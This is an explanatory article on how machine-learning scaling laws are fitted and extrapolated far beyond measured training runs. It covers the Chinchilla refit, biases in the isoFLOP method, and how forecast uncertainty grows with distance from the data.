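# Extrapolating machine-learning scaling laws far beyond the measured range

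## Scaling laws, and the gap between measured runs and forecasts

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to finished training runs, that relates a model's prediction error to the resources used to train it. The best-known scaling laws describe language models, and the resources are model size, the amount of text and the amount of computation. The error falls slowly and very regularly as these grow. This regularity is useful to developers, who can usually afford to train their largest model only once. They train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results, and extend it to predict how well a much larger model should perform.

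Developers usually extend these curves two or three orders of magnitude (factors of ten) past the measured runs. Some forecasters extend them ten or more to estimate the compute needed for transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution.

### Loss, parameters, tokens and compute

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss, measured in nats per token, is the average of −ln p over text it was not trained on, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. A model that always assigned the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. A model that assigned equal probability to all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues,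 2020) would have a loss of 10.8. At a loss of 2, the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the right tokens is about 13.5%. A lower loss is better, but no model can reach zero, because text is not perfectly predictable.

The number of parameters, N, counts the adjustable numbers inside the model. D is the number of training tokens. Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations in the whole training run, in FLOP. For a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, C follows from the other two. Running the model on one token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again. That makes 6N per token, and over the whole run

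C ≈ 6ND.

The Chinchilla model, for example, has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Its developers were aiming for a budget of 5.76 × 10^23. The rule leaves out some computation that grows with the length of text the model reads at once. Kaplan and colleagues also excluded the embedding tables, which turn tokens into vectors, from N because the trends were cleaner without them.

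### From a straight line to a forecast

A power law is a relation of the form y = A·x^(−α). Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log A − α·log x, which is a straight line with slope −α. Kaplan and colleagues found that when they chose the best model size for each compute budget, the loss followed

L(C) = (C_c / C)^0.050,

with C_c equal to about 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP. The exponent, 0.050, is small. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, and halving the loss takes 2^20 times the compute, about a million.

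Two points on such a line are enough to make a forecast. The loss falls from 3.35 nats at 8.6 × 10^17 FLOP to 2.66 nats at 8.6 × 10^19, a factor of 0.79 over two orders of magnitude, which gives an exponent of −0.05. A run of 10^27 FLOP lies 7.06 orders of magnitude past the second point, so the forecast is 2.66 × 10^(−0.05 × 7.06) = 1.18 nats. At 10^40 FLOP, the same line gives 0.26 nats, which means the model would assign a probability of 77% to the right next token of ordinary web text. Kaplan and colleagues did not believe the line extends that far. They wrote that the trend must level off somewhere because natural language has some randomness in it.

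Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put the levelling-off into the formula. Theirs is the paper that introduced Chinchilla, and its equation has become the standard form:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the irreducible loss, or floor. It is the loss of an ideal predictor, and should equal the randomness of the text. A/N^α is the penalty for using only N parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for training on only D tokens. The constants A and B set the size of the two penalties, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. E, A, B, α and β all come from the fit.

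The formula depends on parameters N and tokens D, while most long forecasts use only compute C. For a fixed compute budget C = 6ND, the loss is lowest when N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)). Hoffmann and colleagues found both exponents to be close to one half, so model and dataset should grow together. With this split, both penalties in the formula shrink as C^(−αβ/(α+β)), and the loss becomes a floor plus a single power law in compute.

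With a floor E in the formula, only the reducible loss, L − E, still falls on a straight line. The floor greatly changes long-range forecasts. If it were 1.5 nats, a value chosen for illustration, the new curve through the same two points as before would give a loss of 1.72 nats instead of 1.18 at 10^27 FLOP, and 1.51 instead of 0.26 at 10^40.

The power law also has a lower limit. With very little data, a model can do no better than a best guess, and its loss barely changes as data is added. In *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, Zhao and Ren (2026) describe the power law as the region between this plateau and the loss floor. On their account, a fitted exponent applies only to one family of models over the fitted range, and changing the data or training method can alter both the exponent and the floor.

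### How much of the curve anyone has measured

People often say that scaling laws hold over six to eight orders of magnitude. The figure goes back to a paper by Kaplan and colleagues, which gives several versions of it. The abstract says "more than seven", the summary of findings says "more than six", and a breakdown gives eight for compute, six for parameters and a little over two for data. The models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, or 6.3 orders of magnitude, which matches the paper's figure for parameters. The datasets ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, or three orders, but the joint formula for parameters and data fitted the smallest of them badly.

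The plotted runs span eight orders of magnitude in compute, but the fit covers roughly six. It excludes single-layer models, which did not fall on the line. The change from one layer to two appears as a lump in the curve at about 10^15 FLOP. At the other end, the largest model would have used about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP if it had run for the study's standard 250,000 steps.

Later studies fitted much narrower ranges at larger scales. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters. In one part of the study, they varied model size at each of nine fixed compute budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, a span of 2.7 orders of magnitude. The parametric formula above may effectively rest on an even narrower range, because the fitting method gave less weight to runs below about 10^21 FLOP, which fitted less well.

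Delphi, a suite of models that the open research project Marin released in 2026, shows most clearly why the range of the runs and the range of the fit need separate columns. According to marin-community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the model card for one member of the suite, the runs extend from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP, or 4.5 orders of magnitude. But the team kept the runs at 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 out of the fit to test its forecast against them. The largest run used 300 times the compute behind the forecast, according to the card, so the fit must have stopped near 3 × 10^20 FLOP and covered only two orders of magnitude.

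| Study | Compute span of the runs | Compute span of the fit | Largest run used to test the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | about 8 orders | about 6 orders (roughly 10^15 to 10^21 FLOP) | none beyond the fitted range |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 2.7 orders for the fixed-budget runs | 2.7 orders (6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP) | Chinchilla, 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, 2.3 orders past the fit |
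| marin-community (Delphi) | 4.5 orders (3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP) | about 2 orders (3 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP) | 10^23 FLOP, 2.5 orders past the fit |

"Six to eight orders" is therefore a fair description of one 2020 study, if it refers to compute or parameters. It does not apply to the newer fits or to data.

A short measured range can be a reasonable choice. Very small models extend the range with little extra compute, but they may lie on a part of the curve with a different slope. Hoffmann and colleagues saw slight curvature in their own results and therefore preferred larger models. Most of their models had more than 500 million parameters, whereas many in the earlier study had fewer than 100 million.

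### The distance to the forecasts

The largest training runs far exceed all of these ranges. The research institute Epoch AI, which keeps a public database of models, lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, cites a newer and higher New York Times figure from October 2026, nearly 10^27 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Both numbers are estimates, and the gap between them is small for this field, since even the records that Epoch AI labels "confident" may be off by a factor of three. Larger runs may also exist, since Epoch AI's counts of large models cover only publicly announced models whose compute it can estimate.

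If the frontier in late 2026 is 10^27 FLOP, the runs of 10^30 to 10^40 FLOP discussed in estimates for transformative AI are three to thirteen orders of magnitude larger. Epoch AI reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, 10^30 FLOP is a little over four years away and 10^40 almost nineteen, if the growth could continue that long.

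The length of an extrapolation should be measured from the largest run in the fit, not from the frontier. A frontier run's compute alone doesn't add a point to a scaling law. The run's loss is also needed, measured on the same test text and tokenized the same way as for the smaller runs. From the largest of Hoffmann and colleagues' fixed-budget runs, it is 8.5 orders of magnitude to 10^30 FLOP and 18.5 to 10^40. On a logarithmic axis starting at their smallest budget, about three quarters of the line to 10^30 would be extrapolation, and about seven eighths of the line to 10^40. The tests in the table reached 2.3 and 2.5 orders of magnitude past the fit.

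*Fermi estimate of future training runs*, an essay from mid-2021, estimates future runs at 10^28 to 10^34 FLOP, assuming budgets of $1 billion to $100 billion and falling hardware prices. It then applies a formula from Kaplan and colleagues, with a wide range of constants, to estimate how large the resulting models would be and how much data they would need. The author chose the formula in model size (N) and data (D) over the one in compute alone because it seemed more likely to hold for very large models. A year later, the author noted that the essay already felt out of date, partly because it didn't account for Chinchilla.

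### Three separate questions

Arguments about extrapolation often run together three things that can have different answers.

One question is whether the loss will keep falling as training grows. In the formulas above it always does, by construction. But scale can reduce the loss by at most L − E, and the formulas don't show whether the remaining reduction is worth having. Kaplan and colleagues saw no departure from the trend at the upper end of their range, which is some evidence that the fall continues for a while beyond it, but hardly any evidence about the next ten orders of magnitude.

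The claim that the loss will follow this particular curve is much stricter than the claim that it will keep falling, since a loss that falls more slowly than forecast still falls. With exponents this small, a slight error in slope becomes an enormous error in compute. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute with an exponent of 0.050, and almost five million times with 0.045. Zhao and Ren point out that uncertainty about the exponent widens the forecast with logarithmic distance from the data, even assuming that the power law holds. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that they had no solid theory for any of their laws, and wrote that without one it was hard to say when to trust them.

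Even a correct forecast of loss leaves open how well a model would perform on particular tasks, because an average over all tokens can hide a great deal. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, report that while average loss follows a smooth curve, performance on single tasks may improve, stall or get worse. They also tested the usual method of predicting a model's task score from its loss, using the true loss so that no error could come from the scaling law. Across 66 tasks, the predictions were still off by 3.56 percentage points on average. Their own method, which used the losses on individual tokens and the model's earlier scores, cut that error to 1.99 points. In the Delphi models, scores on some benchmarks stay near chance below about 10^21 FLOP, even while the probabilities the models give to the right answers improve steadily.

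Predicting ability from loss is even harder for transformative AI, because no existing model is an example of it. The 2021 essay uses the human brain as its example instead. It assumes that on any task a person can do in under a second, the brain performs as well as a fully trained model with 10^12 to 10^16 parameters. This range comes from estimates of how much computation the brain does, which differ by a factor of ten thousand.

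## How the curve is fitted, and what the Chinchilla refit changed

Any mistake in the standard formula's five fitted constants carries over into forecasts at larger scales. The best-known set of constants, which Hoffmann and colleagues published with Chinchilla in 2022, contained two mistakes. Researchers at Epoch AI noticed the problem two years later, after extracting the data from one of the paper's figures.

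### From training runs to five constants

A fit starts from a scaling ladder, a set of training runs of increasing size. For each run, researchers choose N and D, along with settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. A badly chosen setting raises the loss, and the increase then appears in the fit as an effect of model size. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed 51 scaling-law papers in *(Mis)Fitting* and tested this on their own models of 12 million to 1 billion parameters. The best learning rate was four times higher for the smallest models than for the largest. When they used one rate for all the models, the fitted law changed dramatically depending on the rate.

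The next step is to record each run's final loss. Hoffmann and colleagues used the smoothed training loss, which is a fair estimate of the loss on unseen text as long as the model rarely sees the same passage twice. These measurements are noisy. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025) collected data on 485 published models and found that retraining a model from a different random start can change its loss by up to 4%, or 0.08 nats at a loss of 2 nats. They also found that adding losses recorded partway through training made the fitted laws much more accurate, provided the first tenth of each run was left out.

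Then comes the choice of formula. The Hoffmann form is arguably the most popular, according to *Ambiguous Fits* (2026).

To fit it, take a trial set of constants and compute a residual for each run,

r = ln(predicted loss) − ln(measured loss).

Because of the logarithms, a residual of 0.01 means that the prediction is about 1% too high. Each residual then earns a penalty known as the Huber loss, which has nothing to do with the model's own loss:

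h(r) = r²/2 if |r| ≤ δ, and δ(|r| − δ/2) otherwise.

The best constants are those with the smallest total penalty. The Huber loss grows only linearly once a residual exceeds δ, so a failed run influences the curve less than it would under a squared penalty. Hoffmann and colleagues set δ to 0.001, which makes the penalty linear once the formula is off by more than 0.1%. With larger values of δ, the curve fitted the small runs too closely and predicted larger held-out runs poorly.

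No equation gives the minimum directly, so an optimiser has to start from a guess and reduce the penalty step by step until further steps bring almost no improvement. Hoffmann and colleagues used L-BFGS, a standard algorithm that chooses each step from the slope of the penalty and an estimate of its curvature. Because it can stop at a local minimum that is not the lowest, they ran it from a grid of 4,500 starting points and kept the best result. The grid combined five values each for α, β and ln E with six each for ln A and ln B.

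### Three estimates of the best model size

Hoffmann and colleagues mainly wanted to know how large a model to train on a given compute budget C. They assumed that the best size grows as C^a and estimated the exponent a in three ways.

The Chinchilla paper's envelope method uses whole training curves, which track loss as compute accumulates. The curves came from models of 70 million to 10 billion parameters, each trained for four different lengths. At each of 1,500 compute levels, the method selects the model with the lowest loss. A power law fitted to the sizes of those models against compute gave an exponent of a = 0.50.

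The isoFLOP method holds compute fixed and varies the model size, N. As N increases, the loss falls and then rises, because models that are too small lack capacity and models that are too large see too little text. "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" fitted a parabola to the loss against log N at each of nine compute budgets and took its lowest point as the best size. A power law fitted to the nine best sizes gave an exponent of a = 0.49.

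The parametric fit applies the procedure described above to the final losses of all the runs. It yields the five constants, which give the exponent a = β/(α+β) = 0.46.

The envelope and isoFLOP methods estimate how to divide compute between parameters and data, but they don't estimate the floor E. The parametric fit estimates E and predicts a loss for any N and D, so long-range forecasts of loss have to use it or a similar fit.

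The 0.04 difference between exponents of 0.46 and 0.50 has a larger effect the further the curve is extrapolated. For a model of 10 trillion parameters, the estimated optimal amount of training data was 292 trillion tokens by the isoFLOP method and 1,425 trillion by the parametric fit. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed the mismatch and attributed it to a slight curvature in their data, combined with a Huber loss that gave less weight to the smaller runs.

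### The refit

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found a simpler explanation. They did not have the original data, so they recovered it from a scatter plot in the original Chinchilla paper, which was in a vector format that stores the position and colour of every dot. Each dot's position gave the run's model size and compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01, because the colour scale had only 256 shades. They recovered 245 of the more than 400 runs. Five of these had trained on less than 0.4 tokens per parameter and had losses up to 70% above those of models with similar budgets, so they excluded those five and repeated the parametric fit on the other 240.

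The standard errors come from a bootstrap. The formula was fitted again to each of 4,000 random samples, and the standard errors measure how much the constants varied between these fits. Each sample consisted of 240 runs drawn from the original 240, with repeats allowed.

| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues | Standard error of the refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
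| A | 406.4 | 482.01 | 124.58 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 | 1,293.23 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |
| a = β/(α+β) | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.02 |

The differences in E and β are far too large to be due to chance. B is five times larger in the refit, but its standard error is so large that this difference means little by itself. A higher B and a higher β largely cancel over the range of the data. For a model of 1 billion parameters trained on 10 billion tokens, both sets of constants predict a loss of 2.63 nats. At Chinchilla's size, the original constants predict 1.92 and the refit predicts 1.97.

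Rounding caused most of the visible misfit. The paper printed β as 0.28, while comments in its source file gave 0.2849. The formula raises the number of tokens, around 10^11, to the power β, so the missing digits inflate the data penalty by 13%, or about 0.04 nats. Besiroglu and colleagues scored the fits by log likelihood, where higher is better. The printed constants scored 562, the unrounded ones 838 and the refit 880, so rounding explains almost seven eighths of the gap between the printed constants and the refit.

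The rest came from the optimiser stopping too early. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the Huber losses over the runs instead of summing them. Averaging leaves the minimum in the same place but makes every improvement in the loss hundreds of times smaller, so the improvements fell below the optimiser's stopping threshold before it had reached the minimum. Sebastian Borgeaud, one of the paper's lead authors, confirmed this after the first version of the refit came out.

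The same fault explains why the original paper's 80% confidence interval for a was so narrow, running from 0.454 to 0.455. The optimiser had stopped early on the bootstrap samples too, so the constants barely moved from their starting values and the estimates varied too little between samples. Besiroglu and colleagues got an interval roughly 50 times wider. The width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval as narrow as the published one would take 50², or 2,500, times their 240 runs. That is 600,000 training runs, and the original team had probably done fewer than 500.

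Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, largely ruled out the possibility that errors in reading the colours had widened the new interval. Their software decoded 115 runs from a different figure in the Chinchilla paper, the isoFLOP plot, which shows loss as height on an axis. They found *a* to be about 0.50, with an interval about 0.045 wide, and could reproduce the original narrow interval by starting every bootstrap fit from the final fitted values. Their data still come from the original training runs, so the result confirms the statistics but does not test whether the law holds for other models.

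### What survived and what did not

The practical advice survived. At the compute-optimal point, a 1% larger model must bring the same reduction in loss as 1% more data, which means that αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Combined with C = 6ND, this gives

N = G·(C/6)^a, where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

With the refitted constants and Chinchilla's budget of 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, the best model has 72 billion parameters and trains on 1.33 trillion tokens, or 18 tokens per parameter. This nearly matches Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. The original constants give 40 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens. The refit made the parametric method agree with the other two methods and with the rule of about 20 tokens per parameter.

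The rule is less certain at larger scales. At 10^26 FLOP and above, Besiroglu and colleagues' fit is compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives 20 as the rule of thumb, but describes it as a calibration against real training runs that does not follow cleanly from the fitted constants. A ratio of 20 is also best only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget. A developer who expects many users may prefer a smaller model trained for longer, because it costs less to run.

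The refit raised the floor of the loss curve by 0.12 nats, about four standard errors, which lowers the reducible loss left at Chinchilla's size from 0.23 nats to 0.16. It also made the curve steeper. With compute split optimally, the reducible loss falls as C^(−0.178) under the new constants, compared with C^(−0.155) under the old ones.

Many people had already used the old constants. In a summary for Epoch AI, Besiroglu and colleagues list examples from work on inference costs, carbon footprints and the supply of training data, along with Epoch AI's own upper bound on the compute needed to train models that could replace human researchers.

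The new constants also depend on choices made in the fitting. When Besiroglu and colleagues put the five outliers back in, E rose to 1.89 and β to 0.45. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, fitted 217 of the Chinchilla runs and got an E of 1.91 by minimising squared error and 1.83 with a Huber loss. Across these fits, E varies by 0.09 nats, three times the standard error in the table. The bootstrap measures only how much the estimate depends on which runs were in the sample, and E depends more on the choice of penalty and the decision to drop outliers.

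### Bias in the parabola method

"Approach 2" in the title of Czech and colleagues' paper is the isoFLOP method, which Meta, DeepSeek, Microsoft and others have since used. It avoids the difficult five-constant fit but has its own bias, even on perfect data.

The trouble is that the valley is not a parabola. Substituting D = C/(6N) into the standard formula gives the loss along a line of fixed compute:

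L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·(6N/C)^β.

If α and β are equal, the loss curve at each compute budget is symmetric in log N, and the fitted parabola has its minimum at the correct model size. If they differ, one side of the curve is steeper and the parabola's minimum shifts. The shift in log N is the same at every budget, so the exponent a is correct but every recommended model size is wrong by the same factor.

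Czech and colleagues demonstrated this on noise-free data generated from the published Chinchilla formula, with compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^21 FLOP. When the tested model sizes ranged from a sixteenth to sixteen times the best size, the method's forecast of the optimal token count at 10^24 FLOP was 5% too low. When they ranged only from half to double the best size, the error was 0.3%. For an invented formula in which α was three times β, the error with the wide range was 23%.

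Extrapolation suffers more when the tested model sizes are off-centre. Researchers have to guess which size will give the lowest loss before they train anything. If their guesses get further off as the compute budget grows, the fitted exponent is wrong, and the error grows with the distance extrapolated. Combining this drift with unequal exponents produced errors of up to 35% at 10^24 FLOP, three orders of magnitude beyond the simulated runs. The published isoFLOP plots for Chinchilla, Llama 3 and DeepSeek all show signs of off-centre sampling.

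For Meta's Llama 3 models, Czech and colleagues recovered the published data and compared the two methods at the largest model's budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The parabola method gave a token count about 60% higher than the parametric fit. Training on that many tokens would waste an estimated 6.5% of the compute, worth $1.4 million. The waste is small relative to the error because the loss changes little near the optimum. For the same reason, a bias of this kind harms a forecast of the best model size much more than a forecast of the loss. The comparison assumes that the standard formula is correct, as Czech and colleagues acknowledge, so it cannot reveal errors that both methods share.

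They recommend a more careful version of the parametric fit. Even in conditions where the parabola method has no bias, its estimates of the exponent had about eight times the variance of those from a parametric fit. In one noise-free test of the parametric fit, the penalty was more than 10^11 times more sensitive to changes along its steepest direction, which mostly involves the exponents, than along its flattest, which mostly involves A and B. An optimiser can therefore settle the exponents and stop while A and B are still wrong. But once α and β are fixed, the formula is linear in E, A and B, so ordinary least squares finds their best values in one step. The search then covers only α and β, and the ratio of sensitivities falls to about 11.

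### Errors in the inputs, and choices that papers leave out

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) noticed another problem in the Chinchilla paper, whose parameter counts do not match the architectures listed beside them. The published counts differ from those given by a standard formula for all 50 models, by 7.4% on average and 15.2% at most. They repeated the parametric fit with the published counts, the standard formula's counts and a third set that nearly reproduces the published ones. The constants hardly changed, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter.

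Schaeffer and colleagues then deliberately distorted the parameter counts. Multiplying every count by the same factor does little harm, because A absorbs the change and the exponents stay the same. Adding the same number to every count bends the line, because it changes small models' counts by a much larger proportion than large ones'. When they added or subtracted up to 40 million parameters, nearly the size of the smallest model, α ranged from 0.20 to 0.48 and E from 1.57 to 1.90. These are extreme cases, but including or excluding the embedding tables causes the same type of error. They conclude that Chinchilla's guidance is durable, which is fair for how to divide compute between parameters and data. The loss forecast is more fragile, because E, the loss floor, can move by a third of a nat, which is more than most of the change in loss that a long extrapolation tries to predict.

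Readers often cannot check such choices. Of the 51 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, 45 fitted a power law, but only 28 described how they fitted the curve and only 19 provided analysis code. Most of those that stated the number of data points used fewer than 50 per law.

Li and colleagues also tested how choices made in the fitting affect the result. On the recovered Chinchilla data, starting the optimiser from the published constants returned almost the same constants, even though the full grid of 4,500 starting points led to a better fit. A researcher who used the published values as a first guess would therefore have appeared to confirm them. The fitted optimum at large budgets was below 18 tokens per parameter when they included only runs of at most 18, and above 22 when they included only runs of at least 22.

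Most of the surveyed papers reported no meaningful check of their scaling law. Those that did mainly compared the law's predictions with results from models a few orders of magnitude larger than the ones used to fit it. Li and colleagues found no consensus on how far beyond the data a law stays accurate.

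## How forecast error grows with distance from the data

A forecast can miss even if the standard formula is right, the floor E is known exactly and the line never bends. Every training run is a little noisy, and the noise tilts the fitted line. The tilt causes little error within the measured range, but the error grows with distance from that range.

### The variance of a forecast

Write R for the reducible loss, L − E. With compute split optimally, R = K·C^(−α_C), where K is a constant and the compute exponent α_C is 0.155 in the original Chinchilla fit and 0.178 in the refit. With x = log10 C and y = ln R, each run i satisfies

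y_i = a + b(x_i − x̄) + ε_i.

Here x̄, the centre of the data, is the average of the x values, and ε_i is noise with variance σ². The slope b equals −α_C·ln 10.

With n runs, the estimate of the height a has variance σ²/n. The estimate of the slope has variance σ²/S, where S = Σ(x_i − x̄)² measures how widely the runs are spread. A forecast at x* combines the error in height, the error in slope multiplied by the distance from the centre, and the new run's own noise. These errors are independent, so their variances add:

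Var(forecast error) = σ²·[1 + 1/n + (x* − x̄)²/S].

Penn State's *Lesson 8*, part of an online statistics course, gives the full derivation. The 1 in the formula represents the noise in the new run, which earlier data cannot remove. The squared-distance term comes from uncertainty in the slope. The fitted line pivots at the centre of the data, so a small error in the slope moves its far end a long way. Far from the data, the squared-distance term dominates, and the standard error grows in proportion to the distance from the centre, measured in orders of magnitude.

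Suppose a ladder has seven runs from 10^18 to 10^21 FLOP, spaced half an order of magnitude apart, so that its centre is at 10^19.5 and S is 7. If σ is 0.02, a typical run lands 2% above or below the line in reducible loss. This is a little more than the noise from random seeds alone. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 0.008 nats among five trainings of a 300-million-parameter model, which would be 0.5% to 1.7% of the reducible loss along this ladder. With seven runs, a 95% interval extends 2.57 standard errors each way.

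| Forecast | Distance from the centre | Standard error | 95% interval for reducible loss | Equivalent in compute, if α_C = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP, one order past the ladder | 2.5 orders | 1.4σ | a factor of 1.08 either way | a factor of 1.6 |
| 10^24 FLOP, three orders past | 4.5 orders | 2.0σ | a factor of 1.11 | a factor of 2.0 |
| 10^31 FLOP, ten orders past | 11.5 orders | 4.5σ | a factor of 1.26 | a factor of 4.6 |

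These errors are surprisingly small, and extrapolating ten orders of magnitude instead of three only slightly more than doubles the standard error. But the logarithm of each factor is proportional to σ, so the factors grow exponentially as runs get noisier. If σ were 10%, a pessimistic value close to the largest seed effect that Choshen and colleagues found, the ten-order forecast would be uncertain by a factor of 3.2 in reducible loss and by 3.3 orders of magnitude in compute.

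The formula can also guide the design of a ladder. Extending the same seven runs down to 10^15 FLOP would cut the standard error at 10^31 from 4.5σ to 2.7σ. Matching that by repeating runs within the original range would take about 22 runs. But the smallest runs help only if they lie on the same line as the others, and Kaplan and colleagues' curve has a lump at about 10^15. Splitting the runs between the two ends of the ladder would minimize the standard error given by the formula, but would leave no way to detect a bend in the middle.

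*Spend Less, Fit Better* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) automates the choice of runs. Its method picks one run at a time, weighing how much of the training budget it would use against how much it should reduce the error at the target scale. That error includes disagreement between rival fits, which the variance formula leaves out. On a benchmark of 65 scaling-law problems, the method was often nearly as accurate as fitting all the runs, while using about 10% of the training budget.

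### Solving for compute instead of loss

Estimates for transformative AI use the curve backwards. They fix a target loss and ask how much compute would reach it. For a target reducible loss R*, the answer is

C* = (K/R*)^(1/α_C), or ln C* = (ln K − ln R*)/α_C.

An error in the log of the reducible loss therefore produces an error in the log of compute that is 1/α_C times as large, or 6.7 times when α_C is 0.15. If the true reducible loss is 10% above the forecast, reaching the target takes 1.1^6.7, or 1.9, times the predicted compute. If it is 10% below, the prediction is too high by a factor of 2.0. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/α_C) times the compute by the same formula, which Zhao and Ren also give. That is about 88 times under the original Chinchilla constants and 49 times under the refit.

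An accurate forecast of loss can thus give a poor estimate of the compute needed to reach a target loss. Chinchilla's reducible loss is about 0.16 nats under the refit, so a 10% error in it is 0.016 nats, less than 1% of the model's total loss. At 10^31 FLOP, the refitted curve is about 0.008 nats above the floor, the same as the seed noise in the 300-million-parameter model. With that much noise, even someone who had trained the 10^31 FLOP model could not reliably tell whether it had reached its target.

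An error in the exponent does damage in proportion to the length of the extrapolation. Starting from a known point with compute C₀ and reducible loss R₀,

log10 C* = log10 C₀ + log10(R₀/R*)/α_C.

Suppose that α_C is estimated at 0.15 and that reaching the target means cutting the reducible loss by a factor of 45, which would take eleven orders of magnitude more compute. If the exponent is really 0.165, it would take 10.0 orders, and if it is 0.135, it would take 12.2. A 10% error in the exponent therefore changes the compute estimate by about a factor of ten.

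In the seven-run example, the 95% interval for the exponent is only about 6% either way. Exponents from real fits have changed by more than that. The Chinchilla refit raised α_C by 15%, which would shorten a gap of eleven orders of magnitude to 9.6 if both losses stayed the same. Errors in the chosen target or the floor, expressed as errors in log reducible loss, are also divided by α_C.

### Why ordinary intervals are too narrow

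According to Penn State's *4.11*, the interval formula requires the new point to lie within the scope of the model, the relation to be linear, and the errors to be independent and normally distributed with equal variance. Extrapolation violates the first condition by definition, and scaling ladders often violate others.

Small samples are the easiest problem to correct. When σ is estimated from seven runs, the correct multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.57, and using the usual 1.96 makes the interval 24% too narrow. With four runs, the multiplier is 4.30. These values are exact for a straight line with normal errors, but the five-constant Chinchilla formula has no equivalent exact correction.

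Independent losses are harder to collect, because taking several losses from one run requires less compute than training a new model for each. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 47 million to 1.7 billion parameters on up to 300 billion tokens. At up to eight points during training, they copied the model, lowered the copy's learning rate and recorded its final loss. They estimate that this roughly halved the compute their experiments required. But losses from the same run share most of their training, and probably much of their random error. If each pair of losses has a correlation of 0.5, nine losses estimate the average only as precisely as 1.8 independent ones would.

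Nearly all of those runs also used the same initial seed and the same stream of data. If that seed were lucky at every scale, the whole line would be too low, and the scatter around it would not reveal this. Repeating runs with different seeds would expose the problem, but researchers have mostly done so with small models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) provides ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Training was mostly consistent, with some outlier runs.

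Outliers matter because a prediction interval depends strongly on the errors being normally distributed. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant and Liu (2026) examined a public collection of language-model runs covering 232 combinations of model size, data and training length, only 18 of which had more than one run. The repeated runs typically differed by 0.027 nats, but in three cases they differed by 0.17 to 0.36 nats, as much as the whole error of the scaling laws fitted to that collection.

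Some papers publish intervals that cover only part of the uncertainty, and they disclose this. Ajroldi and colleagues smoothed their losses before fitting laws for the best learning rate and batch size, then treated the smoothed values as exact. *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation* (2026) gives 95% intervals for its forecast errors, computed by varying only the selection of held-out runs while keeping the fitted laws fixed. It warns that the intervals leave out uncertainty from seeds and from the fit itself.

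None of these intervals allows for a wrong formula. Bryant and Liu point out that a bootstrap interval shrinks as runs accumulate, even if the fitted formula is off by a constant amount everywhere. The intervals would also leave out any error from a drifting slope, a mistaken floor or the existence of another formula that fits equally well.

An interval is judged by its coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside it. In *Conformalized Scaling Laws* (ICML 2026), Bukkapatnam and Karuturi measured coverage on simulated data resembling the Pythia family of language models. Ordinary 95% intervals from a least-squares fit contained 61.3% of the losses at held-out scales beyond the data. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi describe these as confidence intervals. Strictly, a confidence interval is for the average loss at a given scale and omits the noise of a new run, which may explain part of the shortfall.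 Their proposed correction, conformal prediction, reached 89.7% coverage against a target of 90%.

### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction uses past errors, rather than assumptions about the noise, to set the width of a forecast interval. In its simplest version, researchers fit the curve to some of the runs and use it to predict n others, the calibration runs. For a 90% interval, they sort the n errors by absolute size, take the one at position 0.9(n + 1), rounded up, and extend the forecast by that amount in both directions. With 19 calibration runs, this is the 18th smallest error. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use errors on a log scale, so the interval is a percentage of the predicted loss.

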